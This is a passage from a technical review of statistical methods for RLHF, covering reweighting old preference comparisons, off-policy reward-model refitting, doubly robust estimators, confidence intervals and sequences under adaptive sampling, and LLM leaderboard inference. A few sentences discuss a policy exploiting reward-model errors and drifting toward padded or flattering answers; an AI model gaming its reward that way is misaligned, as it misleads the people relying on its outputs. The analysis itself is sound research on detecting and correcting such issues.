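Suppose that the starting policy π₀ wrote both answers independently, and the target is pairs from the current policy π. The prompt and the rater behave the same way under both policies, so their probabilities cancel, and Ackermann and colleagues obtain

weight = [π(A|x) × π(B|x)] / [π₀(A|x) × π₀(B|x)]

If the current policy is three times as likely to write A and half as likely to write B, the weight is 1.5.

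When two different policies wrote the answers, the weight's denominator uses each answer's probability under the policy that wrote it. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives this general form. It estimates the win rate against a chosen opponent for a system that writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the opponent is the policy that wrote the second answer in the data, that answer's ratio is 1, so only the first answer's ratio affects the weight. Estimating a win rate against an old policy can therefore require much less extreme weights than estimating how raters would compare two of the current policy's answers.

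For data pooled from several rounds, a natural denominator is the mixture of all the policies that contributed:

weight = π(A|x) π(B|x) / Σₖ (nₖ/n) πₖ(A|x) πₖ(B|x)

where round k supplied nₖ of the n comparisons. Suppose two rounds of equal size gave a certain pair probabilities of 0.001 and 0.1, and the current policy gives it 0.2. If each comparison's weight used only its own round's policy, the pair would get a weight of 200 when it came from the first round and 2 when it came from the second. With the mixture, its weight is about 4 in either case.

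But the mixture is less exact. The short proof above requires the weight to depend only on the past, while the mixture weight for a first-round comparison also depends on the second round's policy, which was trained partly on that comparison's label. The resulting bias should be small if no single label has much influence on the next policy.

Long answers cause a more serious difficulty. Ackermann and colleagues limited answers in their chatbot experiments to 106 tokens. If the current policy makes each token of a 106-token answer 60% more likely than the old policy did, the ratio for that answer is about e⁵⁰, and the ratio for a pair of such answers is about e¹⁰⁰. The weights average exactly 1 over pairs that the old policy writes, so a weight of e¹⁰⁰ can occur at most about once in e¹⁰⁰ comparisons. No dataset will contain one, so reweighting cannot recover part of the target even though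 no propensity is exactly zero. Once the policy has moved far, most comparisons in a dataset have weights close to zero, and a handful dominate the fit.

### Refitting the reward model to old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues built a training method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, on the pair weight. The starting policy generates 278,496 pairs of answers, and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labels the answer it scores higher in each pair as the winner. A reward model learns from these labels, and the policy trains against it on 100,000 samples. The method then calculates a weight for every old pair under the current policy, refits the reward model with those weights, and continues training the policy. It does this once or twice, for two or three training stages in total, without collecting new labels.

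After each refit, the penalty also measures the policy's distance from the policy at the start of the new stage instead of the original policy, on the grounds that the new reward model is accurate near that starting policy. The system also resets the optimiser and the value network, which predicts how much reward the policy will receive.

Their theorem bounds how far the refitted reward model's loss can exceed the lowest achievable loss on the current policy's pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess is at most

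4W ℜₙ + W C √((2/n) ln(2/δ))

Here W is the largest possible weight, C is the largest possible loss on one comparison, n is the number of comparisons, and ℜₙ measures how easily a model of this kind can fit random noise. If the policy doesn't shift, the same bound holds with W equal to 1. Keeping the second term the same size when W rises from 1 to 10 therefore takes a hundred times as many comparisons, and the bound is useless when W is e¹⁰⁰. The theorem also assumes independent comparisons from one fixed policy, so it doesn't cover data from several adaptive rounds.

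Ackermann and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much worse an unweighted reward model could be, and point out that this limit stays above zero even with unlimited data. This means that weighting might help, but doesn't show that it does.

The experiments compared the method with ordinary proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. The table gives the share of answers that the gold reward model scored higher than reference answers. For the largest model, both reinforcement learning columns show results from GRPO, an algorithm related to PPO.

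| Task and model | DPO | PPO or GRPO | Corrected method, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The corrected method won in every row, by wide margins on summaries and narrow ones on chat. Only the first row is an average over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the corrected method. In a separate experiment, GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The whole procedure took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 549 for PPO.

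Another baseline, weighted preference optimisation, weights DPO by the current policy's probabilities without dividing by the old policy's. This would be correct only if the old policy had generated every possible answer equally often. It beat plain DPO in three of the six settings and lost in the other three.

### How strong the weights really were

Raw weights would have been unusable in these experiments, so Ackermann and colleagues used two devices to tame them. They raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of e¹⁰⁰ into e⁰·¹, or about 1.1. They also replaced the old policy's probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% old policy and 10% current policy. For a raw ratio r, the complete weight is

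(r / (0.9 + 0.1r))⁰·⁰⁰¹

The mixture limits the fraction inside the brackets to at most 10, just as including 10% real comparisons from the current policy would. But the data contain no such comparisons, so the limit introduces bias. The exponent then reduces the maximum from 10 to 10⁰·⁰⁰¹, or about 1.002.

| Raw ratio | Exponent alone | Exponent and mixture |
|---|---|---|
| e⁻³⁰⁰ | 0.74 | 0.74 |
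| e⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e¹⁰⁰ | 1.11 | 1.002 |
| e³⁰⁰ | 1.35 | 1.002 |

No comparison can gain more than about 0.2% in influence. A comparison loses only a tenth of its influence if the current policy has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely to produce it, and half if the policy has become about e⁶⁹³ times less likely to do so. Unless the probability ratios are more extreme than that, the refitted reward model still learns from nearly the same mixture of comparisons as the original. In theory, it should stay close to the parameters that suit the old policy, even though the method was meant to replace them.

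Ackermann and colleagues justify the exponent as approximately taking the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. For an answer of 106 tokens, the geometric mean would need an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009, and for both answers in a pair it would need half that, about 0.005. The chosen exponent is several times weaker than either.

They tried stronger exponents on the summarisation task with Pythia 1B, using two stages and one run per setting. Without the mixture, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for PPO. With the mixture, the weakest exponent gave 74.4%. An exponent of 0.03 would turn e¹⁰⁰ into 20, so the settings cover a wide range of strengths, yet the results show no trend. If the weights caused most of the gain, we would expect their strength to matter more.

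### What else could explain the gain

Single runs on the same task show how the win rate changes when parts of the method are removed. PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Resetting the optimiser and value network raised it to 60.0%. Changing only the reference point of the penalty, while keeping the original reward model, raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three.

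About two thirds of the 12-point improvement therefore appeared without training a new reward model or weighting the comparisons. Resetting the penalty to start from the current policy lets the policy move further from the original. Weakening PPO's ordinary penalty also helped, but it didn't match the full method at any strength tested.

The remaining 4 points reflect several changes, because the full method refits the reward model, weights the comparisons, and resets the value network alongside the new penalty. Refitting might help even with equal weights. If the new fit starts from different random values or processes the comparisons in another order, its chance errors will differ, and a policy that has learned to exploit the old errors may lose some of the score it gained from them.

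The missing experiment is a refit with every weight equal to 1, keeping the new penalty and the resets. Judging by the reported running time, it would have taken about 11 hours per run. It would need several seeds, because the 4-point difference is not large compared with the variation between seeds in the main table. Without this comparison, the results are good evidence that the complete training procedure works, but weak evidence that weighting helps.

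The case for using unaltered weights comes from a toy problem in the same paper. Each answer is a point in a square, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units, far too small to reproduce that surface. Ackermann and colleagues left the weights unaltered because they stay manageable in two dimensions. With the original reward model, PPO improved the policy and then made it worse. When they refit the reward model with weights after every 200,000 samples, the policy became nearly optimal within three stages. Weighting can work as the theory describes when policies overlap enough, but this is difficult to achieve with long text answers.

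### Weighted and doubly robust training without a reward model

Nguyen and colleagues multiplied each comparison's loss in DPO by the same product of ratios, with an upper limit. In tests on summaries, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned from the preferences of a gold reward model. With a weak penalty, plain DPO and most other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse, but the weighted version did not. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred 74.0% of the weighted version's answers to the reference ones, compared with 71.1% for plain DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the weighted version scored 6.3%, plain DPO 5.8%, and a method with a stricter penalty 6.9%.

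Their own explanation is that the method in effect stops training early. As training proceeds, the policy makes most of the old answers less likely, so the weights shrink and the updates fade out before the policy can move into regions where it has no labels. This effect has little to do with unbiased estimation. It is useful, but a developer might get some of the same benefit by stopping training at the right moment.

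Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply the augmented form to comparisons. They estimate how often raters would prefer the current policy's answers to the old policy's. Each comparison contributes

p + ½ (w₁ − w₂)(Z − g)

where p is a preference model's prediction of the win rate against the two old answers, w₁ and w₂ are the ratios of the current policy's probability to the old policy's for each answer, Z is 1 if the rater picked the first answer and 0 otherwise, and g is the predicted chance of that choice.

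Suppose p is 0.6, the ratios are 3 and 0.5, and the model gave the first answer a 70% chance of being picked. If the rater picks it, the correction is ½ × (3 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.375. If the rater picks the other answer, the correction is ½ × (3 − 0.5) × (0 − 0.7) = −0.875. The current policy writes the first answer more often than the old one did, so the estimate rises when the rater picks that answer and falls when the rater doesn't. Over many comparisons, the corrections average out to zero if the predictions are right and remove the predictions' bias if they are wrong.

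Xu and colleagues prove that the remaining bias is at most proportional to the error in the ratios times the error in the preference model. If both errors are around 0.1, their product is around 0.01. This helps when a developer has to estimate the old policy's probabilities because someone else collected the data.

They tested the estimator on film reviews, using a 7-billion-parameter model and a known preference rule that gave a true win rate of 68.1%. They used random numbers between 0 and 1 as the wrong preference model, and the model before fine-tuning as the wrong reference policy. The table converts their mean squared errors into typical errors, in percentage points.

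| What was right | 500 comparisons | 3,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Only the reference policy | 15.8 | 12.9 |
| Only the preference model | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| Neither | 51.5 | 21.4 |

Having one model right clearly helps. But in the second row, where the reference policy is correct, the error hardly changed between 2,000 and 3,000 comparisons, whereas by the theorem it should fall towards zero as comparisons are added. A likely reason is that the ratios were capped at 100. The theorem assumes uncapped ratios, and capping them leaves a bias that more data can't remove. A typical error of 13 points is large for a win rate of 68%.

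For policy training, Xu and colleagues confined the ratios to between 0.04 and 2.5, which limits the correction further. On summaries, the resulting policy beat seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons judged by an OpenAI model. On dialogue, the version with a Bradley–Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons against PPO and did about as well as DPO. Like the other two methods, this one learns from a single set of comparisons collected before training began. None of these experiments tests whether weights remove bias from data collected over several adaptive rounds.

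### When the old and new answers barely overlap

Wu and Choudhury (2025) avoid ratios in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*. They train a reward model on labelled comparisons from one source and unlabelled answers from the target. The model learns to predict the labelled choices while an extra output estimates the distance between its internal features for the two groups, and training reduces that distance. The distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, so it still measures how far apart they are when they don't overlap.

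Reward models trained on English comparisons and unlabelled Korean, Thai and Chinese text predicted choices in those languages correctly 66.1% of the time on average, up from 62.1%. With ten labelled safety comparisons and 130,000 unlabelled examples, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. The current policy can easily generate unlabelled answers, so a developer could try the same approach between rounds of RLHF.

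Wu and Choudhury did not test that use, and it carries a risk that translation does not. A comment and its Korean translation deserve roughly the same score. But if a new policy has begun to produce padded or flattering answers, the reward model needs the features that distinguish those answers in order to score them lower, and this training would teach it to ignore those features.

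## When confidence intervals from adaptively chosen comparisons can be trusted

Weighting can make an estimate right on average, but a developer also needs to know how far off a single estimate might be. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. It contains the true value 95% of the time if the estimate's error, divided by its standard error, follows a standard normal distribution. This is approximately true in a large random sample, but it can be false in adaptively collected data, even when the estimate is unbiased.

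A low propensity alone can make an interval unreliable. In the earlier example with 1,000 raters, half would approve of an answer, and the system showed it to each rater with probability 0.001. The weighted estimate is unbiased, but in 61% of experiments no approving rater sees the answer. Every score is then 0, so the estimate and its estimated standard error are both 0, and the interval has no width. The nominal 95% interval contains the true value in only 39% of experiments.

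A modest bias lowers a confidence interval's coverage only slightly. For three tied arms after 1,000 draws, the formula of Wang and colleagues gave a bias of about 0.36 standard errors, which by itself would lower coverage from 95% to about 93.5%. A bias of one standard error would lower it to 83%.

### When luck decides how noisy the estimate is

Hadad and colleagues open their paper with a simulation of two identical arms, each with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the first half of the experiment, each draw is equally likely to go to either arm. In the second half, each draw goes to the arm with the higher average so far with probability 0.9. Over a million repetitions, the sample mean for arm 1 was too low on average. Inverse propensity weighting removed this bias, but the resulting estimates were not normally distributed.

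The variance of a single round's weighted score is 1/e, where e is the arm's propensity. It is 2 throughout the first half, then 1.1 in the second half if the arm was ahead and 10 if it was behind. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is 0.0125 in runs where the arm was ahead and 0.0245 in runs where it was behind. Runs where it was behind also tend to start with low results, so the distribution of estimates has a long lower tail. About 4.1% of estimates are more than two standard deviations too low and 1.6% are more than two too high, compared with 2.3% on each side for a normal distribution.

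In this mild example, an analyst can estimate the standard error separately in each run. Because the arms are identical, an interval based on that estimate still covers the true value about 95% of the time, although it misses more often on one side than the other. The problem gets worse when an arm's propensity keeps falling, because the weights grow and the tails become heavier.

### Fixing the variance in advance

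Hadad and colleagues correct this by giving each round's score a further weight, h, and dividing the weighted total by the sum of the weights. A round then adds variance in proportion to h²/e, where e is the recorded propensity. If h is the square root of e, this ratio is 1 in every round, whatever the sampling rule did. The total variance of the weighted sum no longer depends on which arm scored well by chance, a condition the sum must meet to become normally distributed in a long experiment. The sum of the weights still varies between runs, but the analyst can calculate it from the propensities.

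In effect, each observation gets a weight of 1/√e instead of 1/e. At a propensity of 0.01, the weight is 10 instead of 100. Setting h to 1 gives ordinary inverse propensity weighting, and setting h to e gives almost exactly the plain average, so the square root is a compromise between them. The table shows the results of all three for the two-stage experiment with 10,000 draws.

| Estimate of arm 1 | Standard error if the arm was ahead | Standard error if it was behind | Bias |
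|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.0120 | 0.0183 | −0.0027 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.0125 | 0.0245 | 0 |
| Square-root weights | 0.0121 | 0.0195 | −0.0015 |

The square-root weights bring back some bias because their sum is random, but this bias is worth accepting to get a valid interval. As data accumulate, the bias shrinks and the ratio of the error to the standard error approaches a normal distribution centred on zero.

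Hadad and colleagues prefer a more elaborate version. They fix the total variance and decide before each round what share of the remainder to allocate to it. If an arm will keep getting most of the draws, the analyst should spread the variance evenly over the remaining rounds. If the arm's propensity is about to collapse, the analyst should allocate more now, while the arm is still likely to be drawn. Their "two-point" rule averages these two plans using the arm's propensity as the weight, because under Thompson sampling the propensity is the algorithm's current probability that the arm is best.

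Experiments of up to 100,000 draws tested these methods on three arms under a modified Thompson sampling rule. The arms' true means were equal (all 1.0), close (1.0, 1.1 and 1.2) or further apart (1.0, 1.5 and 2.0). When the means were equal or close, ordinary intervals around the plain average contained the true mean far less often than their stated rate. The augmented estimator, which adds predictions to inverse propensity weighting, was unbiased but had very wide intervals. Both kinds of stabilising weights gave roughly correct coverage, and the two-point rule gave narrower intervals. The two-point rule worked even for the worst arm in the setting with means further apart, where that arm received only about 50 of the 100,000 draws.

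The plain average often had the smaller mean squared error, especially when the arms differed clearly. A developer who needs only a point estimate may therefore prefer it, but it is unsuitable for reporting a margin of error. The stabilised interval also requires that propensities be recorded and not fall too fast. In the simulations, each arm's propensity in round t was at least t⁻⁰·⁷/3.

### Ties, and a remedy that works batch by batch

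When the best arms tie, the share of draws each one gets can depend on chance, as it did with UCB1. Zhang, Janson and Murphy proved in 2020 that ordinary least squares estimates, which are plain averages for separate arms, then don't become normally distributed as the sample grows under standard bandit algorithms. As a result, confidence intervals can miss the true value too often, and tests can produce too many false positives.

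It is a particular problem when a method fails on ties, because a test is meant to tell a tie from a real difference.

Their remedy applies when data arrive in batches. The rule for choosing arms stays fixed within a batch, so once the earlier batches are known, the new one is an ordinary random sample. The analyst estimates the difference between two arms in each batch separately and divides it by that batch's standard error. If there is no true difference, each ratio is approximately standard normal regardless of the earlier batches, and so is the sum of the ratios divided by the square root of the number of batches.

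Suppose the first of two batches has 500 draws from each arm, the second has 900 from one and 100 from the other, and every draw has a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the arms' averages has a standard error of 0.063 in the first batch and 0.105 in the second. Combining the two differences in this way gives a standard error of 0.056, against 0.049 from the usual formula for the pooled averages. The interval is about 15% wider, but the normal approximation it uses is valid.

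The method also tolerates some drift. If raters become more generous from one batch to the next, both arms' ratings rise by the same amount, and the difference within each batch doesn't change. Hadad and colleagues' main results assume no such drift.

Rounds of iterated RLHF are natural batches if the policy and the rule for pairing answers stay fixed while comparisons come in. Asghari and colleagues update the policy after every 64 comparisons, so their batches would be very small. Every batch also has to contain enough of both kinds of answer.

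### Sampling rules that never settle

The shares can also keep moving because the model behind the sampling rule has the wrong form. LinUCB, a UCB algorithm, predicts results as a linear function of the situation and picks the option with the highest prediction plus bonus. Guo and Xu (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, found that LinUCB may never settle when the true relationship isn't linear. In their numerical examples, standard algorithms oscillated or could end up at any of several limits.

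The earlier reward model that could reward only length swung back and forth similarly. If a rule for choosing comparisons settles on one choice in half of experiments and a different choice in the other half, the estimates can form two clusters, which a normal curve cannot describe. Weighting fixes the target of the estimate, but the size of the error still depends on the weights, which vary with the sequence of choices the rule happened to make.

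In a 2026 revision, Guo and Xu relax the requirement. The original version required the probability of each choice, given the situation, to approach a limit. The revised condition applies to the inverse of that probability after rescaling, so some options can keep getting rarer as long as they do so at a predictable rate. Under this condition, their weighted estimates are consistent and approximately normal, even if the outcome model is wrong. Their intervals had reliable coverage in simulations, including one calibrated to data from HeartSteps, a mobile-health study. They contrast their approach with a concurrent method that allows unstable rules but requires every probability to stay above a fixed minimum and needs either separate data or a way to split the experiment in two.

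Their advice is to use smoother rules, whose choice probabilities change gradually as the estimated scores change. Boltzmann sampling picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(score/temperature). Suppose the estimated gap between two answers varies between +0.02 and −0.02. A rule that always takes the higher score switches answers whenever the sign changes. Under Boltzmann sampling, the probability of picking the first answer varies between 88% and 12% at a temperature of 0.01, but only between 50.5% and 49.5% at a temperature of 1. Algorithms that ignore the situation can also be stable if they explore enough.

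An ideally trained RLHF policy follows a Boltzmann rule, which weights each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05 and two answers equally likely at the start, the same wavering gap would move the policy's probability of choosing one of them between 60% and 40%. A weak penalty therefore makes the data less stable as well as allowing more overoptimisation. Guo and Xu's theorems cover a finite list of options and don't establish that a retrained language model will settle.

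### Intervals that survive repeated looks

The intervals discussed so far assume a sample size chosen in advance. A developer who checks the results every day and stops once they look decisive gives the interval many chances to be wrong. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and checked it 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false result about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs.

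Group sequential trials account for repeated looks at the data by planning a few of them beforehand. A *confidence sequence*, which requires no such plan, is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with at most a 5% probability that any of them misses the true value. Statisticians call this guarantee anytime-valid because it holds no matter when or why the developer stops collecting data.

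One construction uses an imaginary gambler to test whether raters prefer answers A and B equally often. The gambler starts with one unit of money and puts half into a fund that bets on A and half into a fund that bets on B. At each comparison, each fund stakes 40% of its money at even odds, so its balance is multiplied by 1.4 if it wins and by 0.6 if it loses. If the true win rate is 50%, the bets are fair and the expected total stays at one unit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, so reaching 20 is strong evidence against a 50% win rate.

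Suppose A wins exactly 70% of comparisons.

| Comparisons | Wins for A | Ordinary 95% interval | Gambler's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 42% to 98% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 14 | 50% to 90% | 2.6 |
| 30 | 21 | 54% to 86% | 5.9 |
| 40 | 28 | 56% to 84% | 13.4 |
| 50 | 35 | 57% to 83% | 30.6 |

The ordinary interval excludes 50% by the 30th comparison, while the gambler needs between 40 and 50 comparisons to rule it out. To get a full confidence sequence, the analyst runs a similar bet against every possible win rate and keeps the rates for which the gambler's wealth has never reached 20.

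The bets remain fair whatever rule picks the next pair, as long as it picks before the rater answers and the pair's win rate doesn't change. Estimating a single arm's average doesn't require propensities, so the method works even with a deterministic rule such as UCB. The analyst still needs to know something about the results, such as their possible range or a limit on their variance.

Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary confidence intervals. For normally distributed results with a known variance, a classic sequence that goes back to Herbert Robbins is at best about 1.55 times as wide as the ordinary interval, so it needs about 2.4 times as much data to match that interval's width. The analyst has to choose the sample size at which the sequence is narrowest relative to the ordinary interval. At a hundred times that size, the sequence is about 1.8 times as wide as the ordinary interval.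 Hadad and colleagues also found confidence sequences conservative and often wide in their simulations.

The loss of statistical power can be much smaller in practice. Khosravi and Huo's method certified about as many differences between models as the strongest conventional procedure did at a single planned look halfway through a benchmark. But a benchmark has a fixed number of questions, so uncertainty shrinks to zero as the evaluation nears its end. This advantage doesn't apply to an open-ended stream of human comparisons.

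Adaptive sampling can itself slow the narrowing. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, estimate a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and use earlier models' results to choose which questions to ask. Their weighted version of the bet has to limit its stakes so that one very large weight can't wipe the gambler out. With N questions and a smallest sampling probability of h, the largest permitted stake on an accuracy above m is

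1 / (m + 1/(Nh))

With 1,000 questions, uniform sampling and m = 0.5, the limit is 0.67. If the rule makes one question ten times less likely to be chosen, the limit drops to 0.095 and evidence builds up far more slowly. On some datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better than the more sophisticated rules.

### Anytime-valid rankings from human preferences

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, by Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026), applies this kind of evidence to pairwise preferences. Their method, SERPANT, runs a separate test for each possible statement that one language model beats another. It chooses comparisons tournament-style, concentrating on the models hardest to tell apart, and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The method limits the chance of any false statement at any point during the evaluation.

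When many pairs are tested, each one needs stronger evidence. According to Khosravi and Huo, SERPANT divides the permitted error equally among all ordered pairs. Ten models form 90 ordered pairs, so the gambler for each pair has to reach 1,800 instead of 20. With a true win rate of 70% and the best bet size, that takes about 91 comparisons instead of 36. SERPANT saves some comparisons through transitivity. If it has certified that A beats B and B beats C, it ranks A above C without a separate test. This inference is safe when a consistent ranking exists, but it could be wrong if preferences form a cycle.

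The guarantee also depends on where the prompts come from. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the Gao group that studied overoptimisation) points out that SERPANT and similar methods typically assume a stream of independent prompts from one unchanging source. In the paper's simulations, a method of this type declared false winners on a fixed benchmark when each model was better at different questions, and also when several observations came from the same conversation. Raters who continue one conversation over many turns, as Anthropic's did, produce dependent data of this second kind.

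### How far coverage fell with simulated preferences

The closest evidence on reward scores is from Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. They ranked ten language models using a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each answered by all ten models. A reward model replaced the human raters. The answer with the higher score won, and close scores counted as a tie. They ran 1,000 trials of 10,000 comparisons each for every way of choosing pairs.

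The researchers estimated the difference between two models' Bradley–Terry scores. The simulated preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so the researchers defined the true scores as those that fit best when all 45 pairs of models count equally. An unweighted fit to adaptively chosen pairs estimates different scores.

They tried four rules, each of which picked a pair at random a tenth of the time:

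- The greedy rule otherwise compared two of the five models that currently had the highest scores.
- The uncertainty rule favoured models with similar scores.
- "Arena2024" is the rule from Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, a platform that had by then gathered over 240,000 votes on pairs of models' answers. It favours pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the standard error.
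- "Arena2025", a variant of a later rule from the same platform, gave triple weight to each model in the top 30%.

For each rule, the table shows the lowest coverage among the 45 score differences. The intervals were meant to cover 90% of the time.

| Rule | Human choices, unweighted | Human choices, weighted | AI judge alone | AI judge and human choices, unweighted | AI judge and human choices, weighted |
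|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Arena2024 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arena2025 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.88 |

The weighted figures are as good as could be expected. If true coverage is 90%, measured coverage over 1,000 trials varies by about one percentage point by chance, and the lowest of 45 such figures would typically be about 88%. Chance can't explain coverage of 0.40 or 0.50, but these are the worst cases, and other score differences may have had much better coverage.

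Choosing comparisons adaptively doesn't always make ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. Arena2024 spreads its comparisons almost evenly, and ordinary intervals were fine. The greedy rule sends about 92% of its comparisons to the ten pairs among the top five models, so each of those pairs gets about 920 comparisons, while each of the other 35 gets about 22. The random tenth of the sample keeps every pair's probability of being chosen at or above 1 in 450, which keeps the weights bounded.

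Adaptive sampling also helped identify the single best model. A rule designed for that purpose established the right answer in 52% of trials, compared with 38% for uniform sampling. Both figures come from weighted estimates, so a developer can keep the efficiency of adaptive sampling and still get a valid interval.

### An AI judge can reduce the need for human choices but not replace them

Sargent and colleagues also had an AI judge predict the preferred answer on another 30,000 prompts. The judge averaged ratings from ten models. Intervals based on its predictions alone were narrow but centered on the wrong values, with a minimum coverage of zero under every rule. Their method, PP-Rank, corrects the judge's predictions with weighted human choices, much like the doubly robust estimators described earlier. It also estimates how much to rely on the judge, so it falls back on the human choices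 if the judge is useless.

Under the greedy rule, adding the judge to the weighted human data made the intervals 19% narrower and lowered the mean squared error by 36%, with no loss of coverage. The share of trials that established which model was best rose from 52% to 74%. PPI++, a standard method for combining predictions with human labels, did badly without propensity weights because it corrects the judge on all pairs using errors measured mostly on pairs of strong models.

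A good judge also reduces the amount of random sampling needed. In a separate simulation with four models, PP-Rank adjusted its sampling to favour the cheapest models while keeping about the same precision. This cut the cost by 53% with a judge that knew the exact probability of each choice, 14% with a mediocre judge, and almost nothing with an uninformative one.

However, the rate of random sampling can't fall to zero. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the probability of picking a pair tends to zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can keep improving at the usual rate, where a hundred times as many total comparisons make the error ten times smaller. This holds for any fixed judge as long as human choices are noisy. Suppose the probability of comparing one pair in round t is 1/√t. The system will have about 200 comparisons of that pair after 10,000 rounds and about 2,000 after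 a million, so a hundred times as many rounds make the error only about three times smaller. The estimate can still converge to the true win rate, but an interval that assumes the usual rate will be too narrow.

### From ten fixed models to a reward model with a moving policy

The ten models in this study never changed, and each had one score, so the 10,000 comparisons provided more than 1,000 for each score that had to be estimated. A reward model's last layer alone can have 4,096 coefficients, as in Liu and colleagues' example, while each of Wolf and colleagues' rounds supplied 1,000 comparisons. Training the rest of the network adds billions more coefficients. The proofs behind these intervals assume that the data grow while the number of unknowns stays the same. They don't apply when a developer has fewer comparisons than coefficients, so developers need other ways to express a neural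 network's uncertainty.

The sampling conditions are also hard to meet. PP-Rank's theorem requires the rule for choosing pairs to stabilize, every pair to keep a minimum probability of being chosen, and prompts to come from a fixed population. Iterated RLHF can break all three. Sargent and colleagues don't address preferences that shift over time, which they leave to future work. The guarantee holds only at an evaluation time set in advance, so it doesn't cover a team that stops when the ranking looks convincing.

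A fixed target may also not be the one a developer cares about. An interval can be valid for scores averaged over last month's answers but far off for this month's. For the reward model that could reward only length, a narrow interval around +1 would be correct for short answers but wrong for longer ones.

These methods can still answer some questions about iterated RLHF. A developer can save the policy from each round and rank the saved versions. These versions are few and fixed, and the developer controls how often each pair is compared, so the weighted intervals of Sargent and colleagues apply almost directly, as do SERPANT's if the developer wants to stop early. The intervals would show whether raters prefer the fourth round's policy to the third's, but not whether the reward model's scores are right.

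To check the reward model itself, the developer can freeze it, draw prompts at random, have the current policy write two answers to each, and send every pair to a rater. If the model predicts the rater's choice for 72.5% of 1,000 pairs, the ordinary 95% interval for its accuracy is about 70% to 75%. This interval is valid however the training data were chosen, because the model was already fixed when the new sample was drawn. It applies only to that policy and that reward model, so the developer needs a new sample after the next round of training.

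## How neural reward models express uncertainty, and how training uses it

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability, so even an ordinary reward model attaches a confidence to each prediction. A difference of 2.2 means the model predicts a 90% chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring answer. The model is *calibrated* if raters agree with its 90% predictions nine times in ten, with its 60% predictions six times in ten, and so on.

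Calibration is usually measured by expected calibration error. This groups predictions by their stated probability, finds the gap in each group between the average prediction and the share that came true, and averages the gaps weighted by group size. If 800 predictions of 90% come true 85% of the time and 200 predictions of 60% come true 60% of the time, the error is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. A model can have a low error without being useful. For example, if the two answers in each pair appear in random order, a model that predicts 50% for every pair has no calibration error, but it can't tell good answers from bad ones.

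Calibration also differs from certainty about the scores. A model may predict 50% because raters split evenly on a thousand similar pairs, or because its training data contained no similar pairs. More comparisons would not change the first prediction but could move the second to 10% or 90%. Uncertainty that more data could remove is called epistemic, and a single score does not measure it.

A reward model that is well calibrated on old answers may not be well calibrated on new ones. For example, the model described earlier that could reward only length has a calibration error of zero on the pairs it was trained on. But a new policy would supply comparisons between one-paragraph and two-paragraph answers. On these, the model predicts that 73% of raters would pick the longer answer when only 27% would, an error of 0.46.

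### Calibration on the policy's own answers

Most tests of calibration use a fixed benchmark. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tracked calibration during reinforcement learning, using a reward model from their own company, FuturixAI. The model is built on a 27-billion-parameter language model and outputs the probability that an answer to a maths problem is correct. They adjusted these probabilities once, using 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, then froze the reward model while a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained against it. They determined which answers were correct using an answer key that the reward model never saw.

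The reward model's calibration error was 0.074 over 25,600 of the policy's answers. The error was 0.141 for a judge built on the same language model that used next-word probabilities instead of a specially trained output layer. The reward model slightly underestimated the policy's accuracy throughout training, with an average reward 4 to 6 percentage points below the true value.

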